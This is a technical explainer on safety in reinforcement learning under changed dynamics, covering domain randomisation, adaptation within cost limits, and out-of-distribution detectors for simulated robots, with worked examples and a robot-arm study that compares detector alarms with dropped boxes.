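In the earlier example, the fast route is worth 10 − 110p, where p is the collision probability. Suppose p is 0.01 in 90 percent of the simulated warehouses and 0.2 in the rest, which are busier. The fast route is worth 6.81 on average and the slow route 2, so a policy trained with domain randomisation takes the fast route everywhere, including in the busy warehouses, where it is worth −12. A worst-case method would choose the slow route, whereas domain randomisation would choose it only if busy warehouses made up at least about a third of the training. *Physical AI* advises reporting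 results for groups of conditions as well as the average, which would reveal the −12.

The choice of distribution therefore affects safety, and real data can inform it. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) examines methods that fit the distribution to recordings from the real system before training the policy. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) lists others that adjust the distribution after trials on the real robot, and cites a study in which 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved a policy for a pendulum. These methods use data from the target system, so they are also a form of domain adaptation. According to *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), research on domain randomisation has focused mainly on reward and left open whether policies still meet safety constraints after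 a shift.

### Collisions during and after adaptation

Suppose the vehicle in the toy warehouse learned in the quiet aisle and has to adapt to the busy one, where collisions rise from 2 to 10 percent. Reaching the desk gets a correction of ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085. A collision gets ln(0.10/0.02) = +1.61, because collisions are more typical of the target. On average, the correction lowers the aisle's return from 6.92 to 6.87, still well above the perimeter's 5.39, so the adapted policy keeps taking the aisle if we ignore the bonus for varied actions. The busy aisle's true return of 6.20 is also higher than the perimeter's, but its collision rate is twice the limit of 0.05 per crossing.

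Data collection also breaks the limit, because DARC gathers target data with its current policy. If the vehicle crosses the busy aisle 100 times to collect training data for the classifiers, before the policy has adapted, about 10 of those crossings will end in a collision.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that adaptation can sometimes produce safe behaviour by itself. They used DARC to train a simulated humanoid with a task reward of zero. Source episodes always lasted 300 steps, while target episodes ended as soon as the robot fell. The robot learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode, because an episode could continue after a fall only in the source. This works when the harmful event has different consequences in the two domains. In the warehouse, a collision ends the crossing in both domains, so the correction does not penalise it. The humanoid also has to fall in the target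 before the classifiers have any examples of a fall ending an episode.

Adaptation has to start again after the next disturbance. Suppose the collision rate in the aisle doubles to 20 percent, and the vehicle adds 10 new crossings to its 100 old ones. The combined data then show a rate of about 11 percent, so the classifiers would barely detect the change unless someone discarded the old records. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) makes the adapted policy robust to further changes in the dynamics. Its method performed worse than others on some datasets, which the paper attributes to a trade-off between performance and robustness.

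### Collecting target data within a cost limit

The data for adaptation can come from a source other than the unadapted policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts online safe learning, which may execute many unsafe actions before it converges, with offline learning. In the warehouse, a cautious human driver could record crossings after the change, but the recordings would not cover any move the driver avoids, such as hard braking.

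*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot explore but limits the total safety cost. The method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that already meets the limit. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 1 and a cost so far of 0.3, the robot may take an action with an estimated further cost of 0.5, but not one with an estimated further cost of 0.9.

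The robot learns a model of the environment from these runs and plans in it. A planned run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the robot receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid the takeover when it can safely earn more. In one test, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The learned policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy it started from. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, over five random seeds.

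This shows that a robot can learn to adapt without breaking the safety limit, at least when the limit is on expected cost (level I). The proof requires a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model, and a simulator whose error stays within a known bound. Someone therefore still has to choose a set of models, as in robust reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes that the dynamics are regular enough for data from one situation to help predict similar ones, as when a slight skid at low speed helps predict a longer one at high speed.

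The toy aisle has no such intermediate steps. If the collision probability could be as high as 0.2 and the limit is 0.05, the vehicle is not allowed to enter the aisle even once to measure it, so it keeps to the perimeter. If oil then spills on the perimeter track and the vehicle slides further than is possible under any plausible model, even the cautious policy may cause a collision.

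## Detecting changed dynamics in simulated control tasks

If a vehicle slides further than any plausible model predicts, that is evidence that the floor has changed. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector checks for such evidence at every step. It needs only data from normal operation, not an uncertainty set or data from the changed environment. Researchers have mostly tested these detectors in small simulated control tasks, where they can introduce a disturbance at a known step.

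### Comparing each step with a learned prediction

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector called PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model). They first run the trained policy in the training environment for 50 episodes and record every state, action and next state. With 90 percent of these recordings they train five neural networks. Each network takes a state and an action and returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state. For each of these numbers, training minimises

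½ log σ²(s, a) + (s′ − μ(s, a))² / (2σ²(s, a)).

The second term penalises errors less where the variance is large, while the first term keeps the variance from growing everywhere, so the variance comes to represent randomness in the environment itself. The five networks start from different parameters and train on different random resamples of the data, so they tend to disagree where data are scarce.

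During deployment, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and compares them with the next state that actually occurs. The anomaly score is the error of the closest one,

h = min over i of (1/n) Σⱼ (ŝᵢⱼ − s′ⱼ)²,

where ŝᵢ is the i-th sample and n is the number of values in the state. If h reaches a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm. Taking the minimum means that one correct prediction is enough for a step to count as normal.

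Suppose the warehouse vehicle starts braking at a speed of 2 metres per second and measures its speed 0.1 seconds later. On dry concrete (friction coefficient 0.6), the speed is 1.41. If σ is 0.01, the samples range from about 1.38 to 1.44, and one of them matches the measured speed almost exactly. On the oily floor (0.15), the speed is 1.85, so the closest sample is off by about 0.41 and the score is 0.17. The vehicle passes through 1.85 whenever it starts or stops, so that speed is unusual only as the result of braking from 2 metres per second for 0.1 seconds.

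The threshold comes from the remaining five episodes of normal data. The largest normal score worked best in three of the four tasks Haider and colleagues tested, while the mean worked better in the fourth, the running robot HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's episodes last 1,000 steps, compared with 150 or 200 in the other tasks, so its largest normal score comes from about 5,000 steps. If normal scores were independent, a new one would exceed the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). Collecting more normal data therefore raises the threshold and makes the detector less sensitive, even though the detector's predictions are no worse.

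### Three measures of a detector

The most common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen step after the change scores higher than a randomly chosen normal step. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The false-positive rate at 95 percent recall is the share of normal steps that raise an alarm when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95 percent of the changed steps. Detection delay is the number of steps from the change to the first alarm.

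For example, suppose four normal steps have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four changed steps have scores of 3.5, 5, 6 and 7. The changed step has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. To catch all four changed steps, the threshold has to be at most 3.5, and then at least one of the four normal steps raises a false alarm. With a threshold of 8, the AUROC is still 0.94, but the detector never raises an alarm.

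### Minor and severe disturbances

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on CartPole, HalfCheetah and two robot-arm tasks, Reacher and Pusher. At a random step in each episode, they changed the robot's mass, scaled its commands, added an offset or noise to them, or applied a constant force to one body part. Minor disturbances changed the original values by 1 percent and severe ones by up to 100 percent.

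| PEDM's AUROC | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor disturbances | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Severe disturbances | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

When the researchers used the spread of the predictions, instead of their error, as the score, AUROC fell to about 0.49 on CartPole and 0.48 on Reacher. They suspect that the networks often make similar errors with too much confidence. In the braking example, all five networks were trained only on dry floors, so they would all predict the same wrong speed, 1.41.

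The CartPole result also shows why it helps a detector to use the action as well as the state. Detectors that used only states scored between 0.39 and 0.55 under severe disturbances, because the policy corrected the errors and kept the pole in familiar positions. PEDM could still detect that the same push now had a different effect.

Haider and colleagues consider missing minor disturbances tolerable because these barely affected the reward. However, as in the busy aisle, collisions can rise sharply while the reward drops only slightly. The researchers also acknowledge that an MDP can change drastically without affecting the reward, and they left such cases out. The opposite problem occurs on CartPole, where severe disturbances reduced the reward by only 2 percent, so many of PEDM's alarms there were for changes the policy could handle. A test that labels every step after a change as abnormal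 measures how well a detector recognises change, but comparing the detector's alarms with accidents would need a different experiment.

### Sensor faults and changed physics

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the environment's dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics. In MDP terms, sensory anomalies alter the observation mechanism p(o | s) and semantic anomalies alter the transitions P(s′ | s, a). The word "semantic" comes from image classification, where it refers to new classes of object. Scaling the motor commands counts as a semantic anomaly because it changes the effect of each command.

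A change in the reward R or the starting distribution μ0 fits neither definition. Detectors that do not take the reward as input cannot detect a change in it, and an unusual starting position can be detected only if the states that follow are unfamiliar.

Sensory and semantic anomalies differ in their cause, which may not be identifiable from the data, as with the mirrored camera (sensory) and the reversed motors (semantic). PEDM was designed to detect changed dynamics, but it also detected randomly noisy sensors with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all seven tasks of an older benchmark.

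PEDM had more trouble with sensors that drift slowly, where its AUROC was as low as 0.57. Suppose the error of a position sensor grows by 1 millimetre per step. PEDM predicts each reading from the previous one, which already contains almost the same error, so the prediction is never off by more than about a millimetre. After 500 steps, the vehicle is half a metre from its measured position. Drift reduced the reward less than the other sensor faults in the benchmark, but half a metre can be enough to hit a shelf.

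### Errors that build up over several steps

Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect errors that persist over time, such as those from a smudge on a camera lens. DEXTER takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes several hundred features, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these features. It repeatedly splits the data at random values, and a point isolated after only a few splits counts as unusual. DEXTER averages the results across the state variables to get a score Aₜ.

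A second version, DEXTER+C, adds a sequential decision rule called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā),

where Ā is the average normal score. The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit, which the researchers set so that about 1 percent of normal episodes would trigger it. If Ā is 0.40 and a fault raises every score to 0.45, the sum grows by 0.05 per step and exceeds a limit of 1 after 21 steps. A single score of 0.45 might be too ordinary to trigger an alarm.

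In the main tests, the policy learned with random noise, which was also present at the start of each test episode. At a random step, the noise became correlated over time, for example according to

Yₜ = 0.95 Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where εₜ is a new random error. When this noise affected the observations, PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59, and DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests. In one CartPole test, DEXTER+C took 13 steps on average to raise an alarm, while PEDM with the same CUSUM rule took 133.

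The order reversed for most of the severe changes in dynamics, with PEDM doing better than DEXTER. When a strong constant force acted on the CartPole pole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.00 and raised an alarm after about one step. DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.56, and DEXTER+C raised no alarm within the 200-step episode. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Their results show that a high AUROC does not guarantee an alarm. Under a strong force in Reacher, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, but with the CUSUM rule it almost never raised an alarm before the episode ended.

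On CartPole, DEXTER's AUROC was lower for severe disturbances than for minor ones across all five disturbance types. The researchers attribute its weaker results on severe disturbances to its need for a longer window of data. That could explain why detection is slow, but not why a larger disturbance would be harder to detect.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 features with two. One is the mean of the ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

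k = s · exp(−d/σ²), with d = Σᵢ (x_latest − xᵢ)².

Here s and σ are sensitivity settings. Training DEEDEE took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. In 24 tests with correlated noise, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 and than PEDM in 23. According to the paper's text, DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 24, but the paper's table shows PEDM ahead in one, with an AUROC of 0.87 to DEEDEE's 0.82.

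Neither feature measures correlation over time, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the method works. Part of the reason may be that correlated errors cancel out less when averaged over a window. The mean of ten independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the errors are just as large but have a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.92, almost three times as large.

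The simple features do worse when the dynamics change abruptly. In Reacher, PEDM scored much higher than DEEDEE on four of the five severe disturbances, for example 0.98 compared with 0.65 when a force acted on the arm. DEEDEE also needs additional data to tune σ, a limitation noted in the paper.

### Scores that rise without a disturbance

These tests compare a detector's scores before and after a change in the same episode. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) show in *OOD-RL-Bench* that this can make a detector look better than it is. Their benchmark uses LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land. A detector's scores can rise as the craft approaches the ground, even if nothing is wrong. To measure this effect, they took undisturbed flights and labelled every step after the first third as abnormal, although nothing had changed. One detector, which measures how quickly similar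 trajectories diverge, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on these flights.

The benchmark therefore pairs every disturbed flight with an undisturbed one that has the same random seed, and compares the detector's scores for the two flights at the same step. With this matched-time comparison, the trajectory detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 and PEDM's from 0.94 to 0.87. Engineers can make this comparison only in testing, because a real flight has no matching undisturbed flight.

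Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine kinds of change, with 20 disturbed flights for each. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each change. The window detector computes simple statistics over recent steps, and the density detector measures how rare a reading is. If a flight ends without an alarm, its delay is counted as 334 steps, the maximum.

| Change | Component | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Delay (steps) |
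|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or shuffled readings | Observations | Window | 0.998–0.999 | 0.00 | under 1 |
| Sudden shift in readings | Observations | Density | 0.997 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.85 | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | Transitions | Density | 0.919 | 0.51 | 45 |
| Larger movements at every step | Transitions | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.17 | 297 |
| Larger movements when the main engine fires | Transitions | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.88 | 334 |
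| Gradually growing movements | Transitions | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.49 | 326 |

PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but its average delay was 272 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to its threshold, the largest score in normal data, which many abnormal scores exceeded only late in the flight. The window detector averaged an AUROC of 0.839 and a delay of 49 steps, so it would often be the better choice for stopping a vehicle in time.

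The labels may partly explain the low AUROC for the main-engine change. The benchmark labels every step after the change as abnormal, although the physics differ only when the engine fires. Suppose it fires in 3 out of 10 steps and the other steps look normal. A detector that recognises every altered step would then have an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The near-perfect results for faulty readings also call for some caution, because the researchers altered the recordings after the flight. The policy never acted on a false reading, and the craft flew as usual. On a real vehicle, a false reading changes the next command, and the fault may cause an accident before the detector has enough data.

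### Predicting a transition backwards

A large prediction error can mean that the dynamics have changed or that the movement is always hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate these cases with a second model that predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. Their detector, ACTI, compares the two predictions:

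iₜ = log q_forward(s′ | s, a) − log q_backward(s | s′, a).

If a movement is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out. ACTI measures how far iₜ is from its usual value at that step of an episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors in six tasks, with ten separately trained policies per task. ACTI had the highest AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. The researchers also tested a forward-only version of ACTI, which had no backward model but was otherwise the same. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower than the forward-only version's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.004 lower to 0.001 higher, and the forward-only version raised alarms about two steps sooner. Comparing forward and backward predictions therefore brought no measurable advantage, and the researchers recommend the forward-only version.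 In other comparisons, averaging over 20 steps increased AUROC by 0.040, including the action increased it by 0.010, and comparing each score with the normal value for its step increased it by 0.009.

The study also guards against two evaluation errors. If researchers choose the strength of a disturbance after seeing the detectors' results, they can unintentionally favour one detector. If they treat episodes from a single policy as independent evidence, they underestimate the uncertainty. In an early trial with one policy and no matched-time comparison, including the action seemed to increase AUROC by 0.09, nine times the final figure.

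These averages cover only four of the nine kinds of change, because only four met the study's criteria in all six tasks. Three of them alter observations, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. The criteria excluded action-dependent changes whose trigger occurred in less than 20 percent of normal steps. A fault that appears only during emergency braking would not qualify, although it could matter more for safety than a constant one.

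PEDM's average delay in this study was 12.5 steps, compared with 272 in OOD-RL-Bench, but the kinds of change and the thresholds both differ. Here, most detectors used a threshold that about 5 percent of normal steps exceed. A short delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged 5 percent of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average. On a vehicle that makes ten decisions per second, that detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

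In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Müller and colleagues argued that much of this research is ordinary anomaly detection that uses reinforcement learning as a source of data. The later DEXTER and DEEDEE fit this description, because neither uses the action and both could monitor a pump just as well. Including the action helped only a little in the irreversibility study, which also seems to support the argument, but Mittag and colleagues explain that their policies almost always choose the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information. Including it helped much more on CartPole, where the policy's corrections hid the disturbance.

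### Changes that a detector misses

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between an agent reaching states it rarely saw in training and an environment whose transitions have changed. It argues that detectors designed for one cause miss the other. A detector that checks how certain the policy's value estimates are would not flag an oily floor, because the vehicle's position and speed are familiar. PEDM could miss a new corridor, even if the policy never learned to steer there, because the wheels grip as usual and PEDM still predicts the vehicle's motion correctly.

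To cover both causes, Prashant and colleagues train a model of normal transitions and compare each new error with a sorted list of errors from normal data. A threshold set from normal data can limit only how often normal steps raise an alarm, although they present the result as a guarantee on the detection rate. That rate depends on how much a change increases the error, which cannot be determined from normal data.

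The busy aisle is difficult for any detector that scores one transition at a time, because only the frequency of collisions has changed. The detector can either accept collisions as normal or flag every one, just as it would in the quiet aisle. Detecting the rise from 2 to 10 percent requires counting collisions, unless the sensors also record warning signs such as the number of people in the aisle.

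A detector can also use only the data that the policy collects. If the vehicle always takes the perimeter track, oil in the aisle doesn't affect any transition it experiences, so no threshold would produce an alarm. The oil would become detectable only when a blocked track forced the vehicle through the aisle. *GalilAI* (2021) proposes active experiments, in which the agent chooses actions that can reveal whether the environment has changed. The vehicle could, for example, brake hard in the aisle to test the floor. If the floor is oily and a worker stands 1 metre ahead, a test at 2 metres per second would itself cause the collision.

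## A robot arm whose alarms are compared with its accidents

An alarm prevents an accident only if it comes while the fallback policy can still help. The detector tests described so far measured how well or how quickly a detector recognises a change, but did not record accidents. Haider and colleagues (2024) recorded both detection and accidents with a simulated robot arm. They counted how often the arm dropped its load under five disturbances, then worked out how early an alarm was needed to prevent each accident.

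### Deliveries and dropped boxes

The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. It has to pick up a box from a table and move it to a goal on the table or in mid-air. The policy observes the goal and 25 numbers that describe the positions and movements of the gripper and the box. The researchers trained the policy for 3 million steps and then froze it. In normal conditions it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes.

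According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for this task, *Pick And Place*, an episode lasts 50 steps by default and the policy makes 25 decisions per second, so the arm has 2 seconds to move the box to the goal. The reward is −1 for every step in which the box is away from the goal and 0 otherwise. The lowest average total reward per episode in the experiment, −48.52, is consistent with 50-step episodes.

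The safety requirement is separate from the reward. An episode counts as safety-critical if the box falls to the floor or drops more than 10 centimetres onto the table. The researchers ran the frozen policy for 100 episodes under each disturbance.

| Disturbance | Component | Average reward | Successes | Safety-critical episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −6.96 | 99 | 0 |
| Big box (twice the size in each dimension) | P | −48.52 | 14 | 52 |
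| Heavy box (20 times the weight) | P | −19.41 | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | P | −34.03 | 56 | 36 |
| Box starts near the edges of the table | μ0 | −20.20 | 89 | 12 |
| Box moves at 0.25 metres per second | P, μ0 | −47.02 | 44 | 68 |

The second column is a reconstruction, because the paper does not sort the disturbances by component. The policy does not observe the box's size, weight or shape, so a change in any of them appears as a change in the results of its actions, P. The box normally starts within 15 centimetres of the gripper in each horizontal direction, so starting it at the table's edges changes μ0. The moving box changes both μ0, because it starts with an unfamiliar velocity, and P, because it keeps going when nothing pushes it. If the state included the weight, the heavy box would move from P to μ0, as the oil spill did.

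Of the 100 episodes with the heavy box, 82 were successful and 30 were safety-critical, so at least 12 were both. In those, the arm presumably dropped the box, picked it up again and delivered it. At least 12 of the moving-box episodes were also both successful and safety-critical.

Average reward predicts these accidents poorly. The heavy box and the unusual starting positions reduced it by about the same amount, but the heavy box caused two and a half times as many accidents. The MDP component that a disturbance affects is no better a predictor, because the number of safety-critical episodes ranged from 30 to 68 across the four disturbances that affect P.

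In the Fraunhofer example described earlier, a robot that has learned to stack cubes can still handle a larger cube but not a sphere. This arm delivered the sphere in 56 episodes and the big box in only 14. The tasks differ, but the result shows that an engineer can't easily predict which unfamiliar object will be harmless.

### Competing definitions of "unknown"

A detector needs a definition of what counts as unknown. In image classification, an object is unknown if its class was absent in training, but a control task has no such classes. Haider and colleagues distinguish three causes of unknown situations: the environment has changed, the agent explored too little of it, or the agent learned too little from what it explored. The experiment is about the first cause; testers could in principle discover the other two in the training environment.

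The paper then lists several criteria for deciding whether a situation is unknown. The strictest treats every situation that did not occur in training as unknown, while the others also count situations similar to those in training as known. The criteria give different answers for the heavy box.

| Basis of comparison | Is the heavy box unknown? |
|---|---|
| Exact match with training | Yes, but so is almost every normal episode |
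| Single states | Only if the lift leads to unusual positions or speeds |
| Trajectories | Only once the box departs from its usual path |
| Process (the MDP that produces the data) | Once the arm tries to lift it |
| Context, such as weight or friction | Yes, from the start |
| Meaning, such as the type of object | No, it is still a box |
| Future reward | To some extent, because deliveries take longer |
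| Task | No, the arm still has to deliver a box |

Haider and colleagues find the strictest definition the most appealing for safety because the agent's behaviour in these situations is already known, which permits strict guarantees. But this definition also rules out any generalisation. The box starts at a random point in a continuous range, so an episode practically never repeats a training episode exactly, and a detector that required an exact match would stop the arm almost every time.

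Distances between trajectories can also be misleading. Suppose the gripper's height at four successive steps in training was 0, 1, 2 and 3. A path with the same shape but 2 units higher (2, 3, 4, 5) has a total distance of 8 from the training path, while one that jerks up and down (1, 0, 3, 2) has a distance of only 4 and so counts as more similar.

None of the definitions in the table refers to harm. The one based on future reward comes closest to measuring consequences, but an agent usually has no access to the reward during deployment. Even if it did, this arm's reward is the same for a dropped box as for a late one.

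### Three detectors, scored by change and by accident

The researchers tested three detectors, each based on one of the first three kinds of similarity. All of them compute a distance dₜ at every step and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold θ. (The paper writes the scores as similarities, which are negative distances, but its threshold rule treats low values as normal and so works only for distances.)

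- S-KNN compares the current state with the nearest states in the training data, using the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.
- The LSTM detector, a neural network with a memory, predicts the next few states and measures how far they are from the actual ones.
- PEDM, the dynamics model described earlier, predicts the next state from the current state and action.

All three detectors were trained on 100 normal episodes. In the first scoring, every step of a disturbed episode counts as abnormal and every step of an undisturbed one as normal. The average AUROC was 0.90 for S-KNN, 0.89 for the LSTM and 0.90 for PEDM, so the detectors look about equally good.

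The second scoring starts from the accident. If a detector raises an alarm at step t_d and the safety-critical event happens at step t_c, the buffer time is

t_b = t_c − t_d.

A negative buffer means the alarm came too late. The researchers set each threshold so that 99 percent of steps in separate normal data stayed below it. With the sphere, S-KNN and the LSTM often raised their first alarm only after the accident, despite AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98. With the unusual starting positions, S-KNN had the longest buffers, because a box near the table's edge is already unusual in the first observation.

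Buffer time differs from the detection delay that Mittag and colleagues measured. Detection delay starts when the disturbance starts, and it does not show whether an alarm comes before an accident.

### Replaying an episode backwards

To find out how much buffer the arm needs, Haider and colleagues replayed every episode that contained an accident. Suppose the box falls at step 30. They restart the simulation from the same initial conditions, let the policy act as before, and at step 29 switch to the fallback policy, which stops the arm from moving. If the box still falls, they try again with a switch at step 28, then 27, and so on. If the first switch that prevents the accident is at step 12, the required buffer is 18 steps. The method needs a deterministic simulation, because otherwise the box might fall at a different time in each replay.

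An alarm that meets this deadline counts as a true positive, and a late or missing alarm counts as a false negative. An alarm in an episode without an accident counts as a false positive. Each table cell lists the results for S-KNN, the LSTM and PEDM, in that order.

| Disturbance | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
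| Heavy box | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Unusual start | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.70 / 0.52 |
| Moving box | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Average | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.81 |

The contrast is sharpest for the moving box, where all three detectors recognise the disturbance almost perfectly but raise an alarm in time for fewer than a third of the accidents. The detectors account for only part of this shortfall, because stopping the arm could have prevented just 27 of the 68 accidents. The box moves at 0.25 metres per second, or half a metre in a 2-second episode, so some boxes may have slid off the table however early the arm stopped.

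The published rates match whole numbers of episodes only if these unpreventable accidents count as missed. For example, PEDM's 0.29 is 20 out of 68, and no whole number of episodes out of 27 rounds to that rate. The highest possible rate for the moving box is therefore 27/68, or about 0.40. Converting the rates to episode counts separates accidents the detector missed from those the fallback could not prevent. The seconds in the next table assume 25 steps per second.

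| Disturbance | Accidents | Preventable by stopping | Average required buffer | Timely PEDM alarms | Accidents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 52 | 51 | 12.64 steps (0.51 s) | 51 | 1 |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 18.86 steps (0.75 s) | 13 | 17 |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16.34 steps (0.65 s) | 29 | 7 |
| Unusual start | 12 | 11 | 9.90 steps (0.40 s) | 9 | 3 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.22 steps (0.81 s) | 20 | 48 |
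| Total | 198 | 151 | – | 122 | 76 |

PEDM gave a timely alarm for 122 of the 151 preventable accidents, or 81 percent, which is higher than its average rate of 65 percent. If the safety requirement were at most 5 accidents per 100 episodes, PEDM with this fallback would meet it for the big box and the unusual starting positions, but not for the other three disturbances.

The heavy box has the opposite problem from the moving box. Stopping could have prevented all 30 accidents, but PEDM gave a timely alarm for only 13 of them and S-KNN for 3. The arm can't tell that the box is heavy until it tries to lift it, and on average it has to stop about 19 steps before the accident to prevent it. If the arm starts to lose its grip soon after the lift, it has only a few steps between the first evidence that the box is heavy and the last chance to stop in time.

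### One percent per step

The false-positive rates are high even though the threshold lets only 1 percent of normal steps trigger an alarm. One reason is that the detector checks every step, while a single alarm is enough to stop the episode. If the scores at different steps were independent, the probability of at least one alarm in a normal episode of 50 steps would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

An arm that succeeds 99 times out of 100 would then stop unnecessarily in about 39 percent of its normal episodes.

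S-KNN's false-positive rate for the heavy box, 0.40, is close to what such random alarms would produce. S-KNN met the deadline in 3 out of 30 episodes, and some of those timely alarms may also have been luck. If the deadline came at step 10, random alarms would meet it in about 10 percent of episodes.

Successive scores are usually correlated, so the calculation overestimates how many normal episodes contain an alarm. If alarms came in runs of five steps, a new run would start at only about 0.2 percent of steps, and about 10 percent of normal episodes would contain one. Finding the actual figure requires a test on whole episodes, because it can't be worked out from the percentage of steps alone.

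An engineer can also set the threshold by episode, by recording the highest score in each normal episode and choosing a threshold that only 1 percent of these maxima exceed. This takes at least 99 normal episodes, by the 1/(n + 1) rule for exceeding the largest of n earlier scores. It also makes the detector less sensitive, because with 50 independent steps per episode, a limit of 1 percent per episode allows an alarm at only 0.02 percent of normal steps, one fiftieth of the original rate.

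The detectors correctly registered the big box, the sphere and the moving box as changes, but no accident followed. This, rather than repeated checks, explains the false-positive rates near 1. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific" as an indicator of danger.

Once a disturbance is present, the alarms do little to separate dangerous episodes from harmless ones. A device that stopped the arm at the first step of every episode would have a false-positive rate of 1 and, if stopping that early prevented every preventable accident, an average true-positive rate of 0.84 over the five disturbances. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate would be −0.16, the same as for PEDM, while S-KNN and the LSTM are at about −0.3. PEDM's advantage over the device is that it lets many normal episodes continue.

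False alarms also differ in whether they stop an attempt that would have succeeded. With the big box, 48 episodes had no accident, but the arm succeeded in only 14 episodes in all, so most of the unnecessary stops interrupted attempts that would have failed anyway. With the unusual starting positions, at least 77 of the 88 episodes without an accident were successful. PEDM raised an alarm in about 46 of the 88, so most of these stops would have prevented a successful delivery.

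### A fallback that does nothing

The results depend on the fallback policy as much as on the detector. If the arm could lower the box to the table instead of just stopping, it might prevent more accidents and need a different amount of warning. The true-positive rates would then change even if every alarm came at the same step.

The scoring also assumes that stopping earlier is at least as good as stopping later. Suppose the arm holds a slipping sphere 30 centimetres above the table at step 15, lowers it to 5 centimetres by step 20, lifts it again and drops it at step 30. The backward search would find that stopping at step 20 prevents the accident, because a fall of 5 centimetres is harmless. An alarm at step 15 would then count as timely, even though stopping there would drop the sphere from 30 centimetres.

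Unnecessary stops could cause accidents in the same way. Haider and colleagues replayed only the episodes that had ended in an accident, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping would have caused accidents in any of the others. The 76 accidents left under PEDM are therefore the fewest that could have occurred.

The experiment tests one trained policy on one simulated task. The researchers chose the five disturbances, and acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a disturbance is no longer an unknown unknown once someone has specified it. The averages give each disturbance equal weight, although a real arm would probably encounter heavy boxes more often than boxes that move by themselves. The numbers are also small, so PEDM's 9 timely alarms for 12 accidents are compatible with true rates from about 47 to 91 percent.

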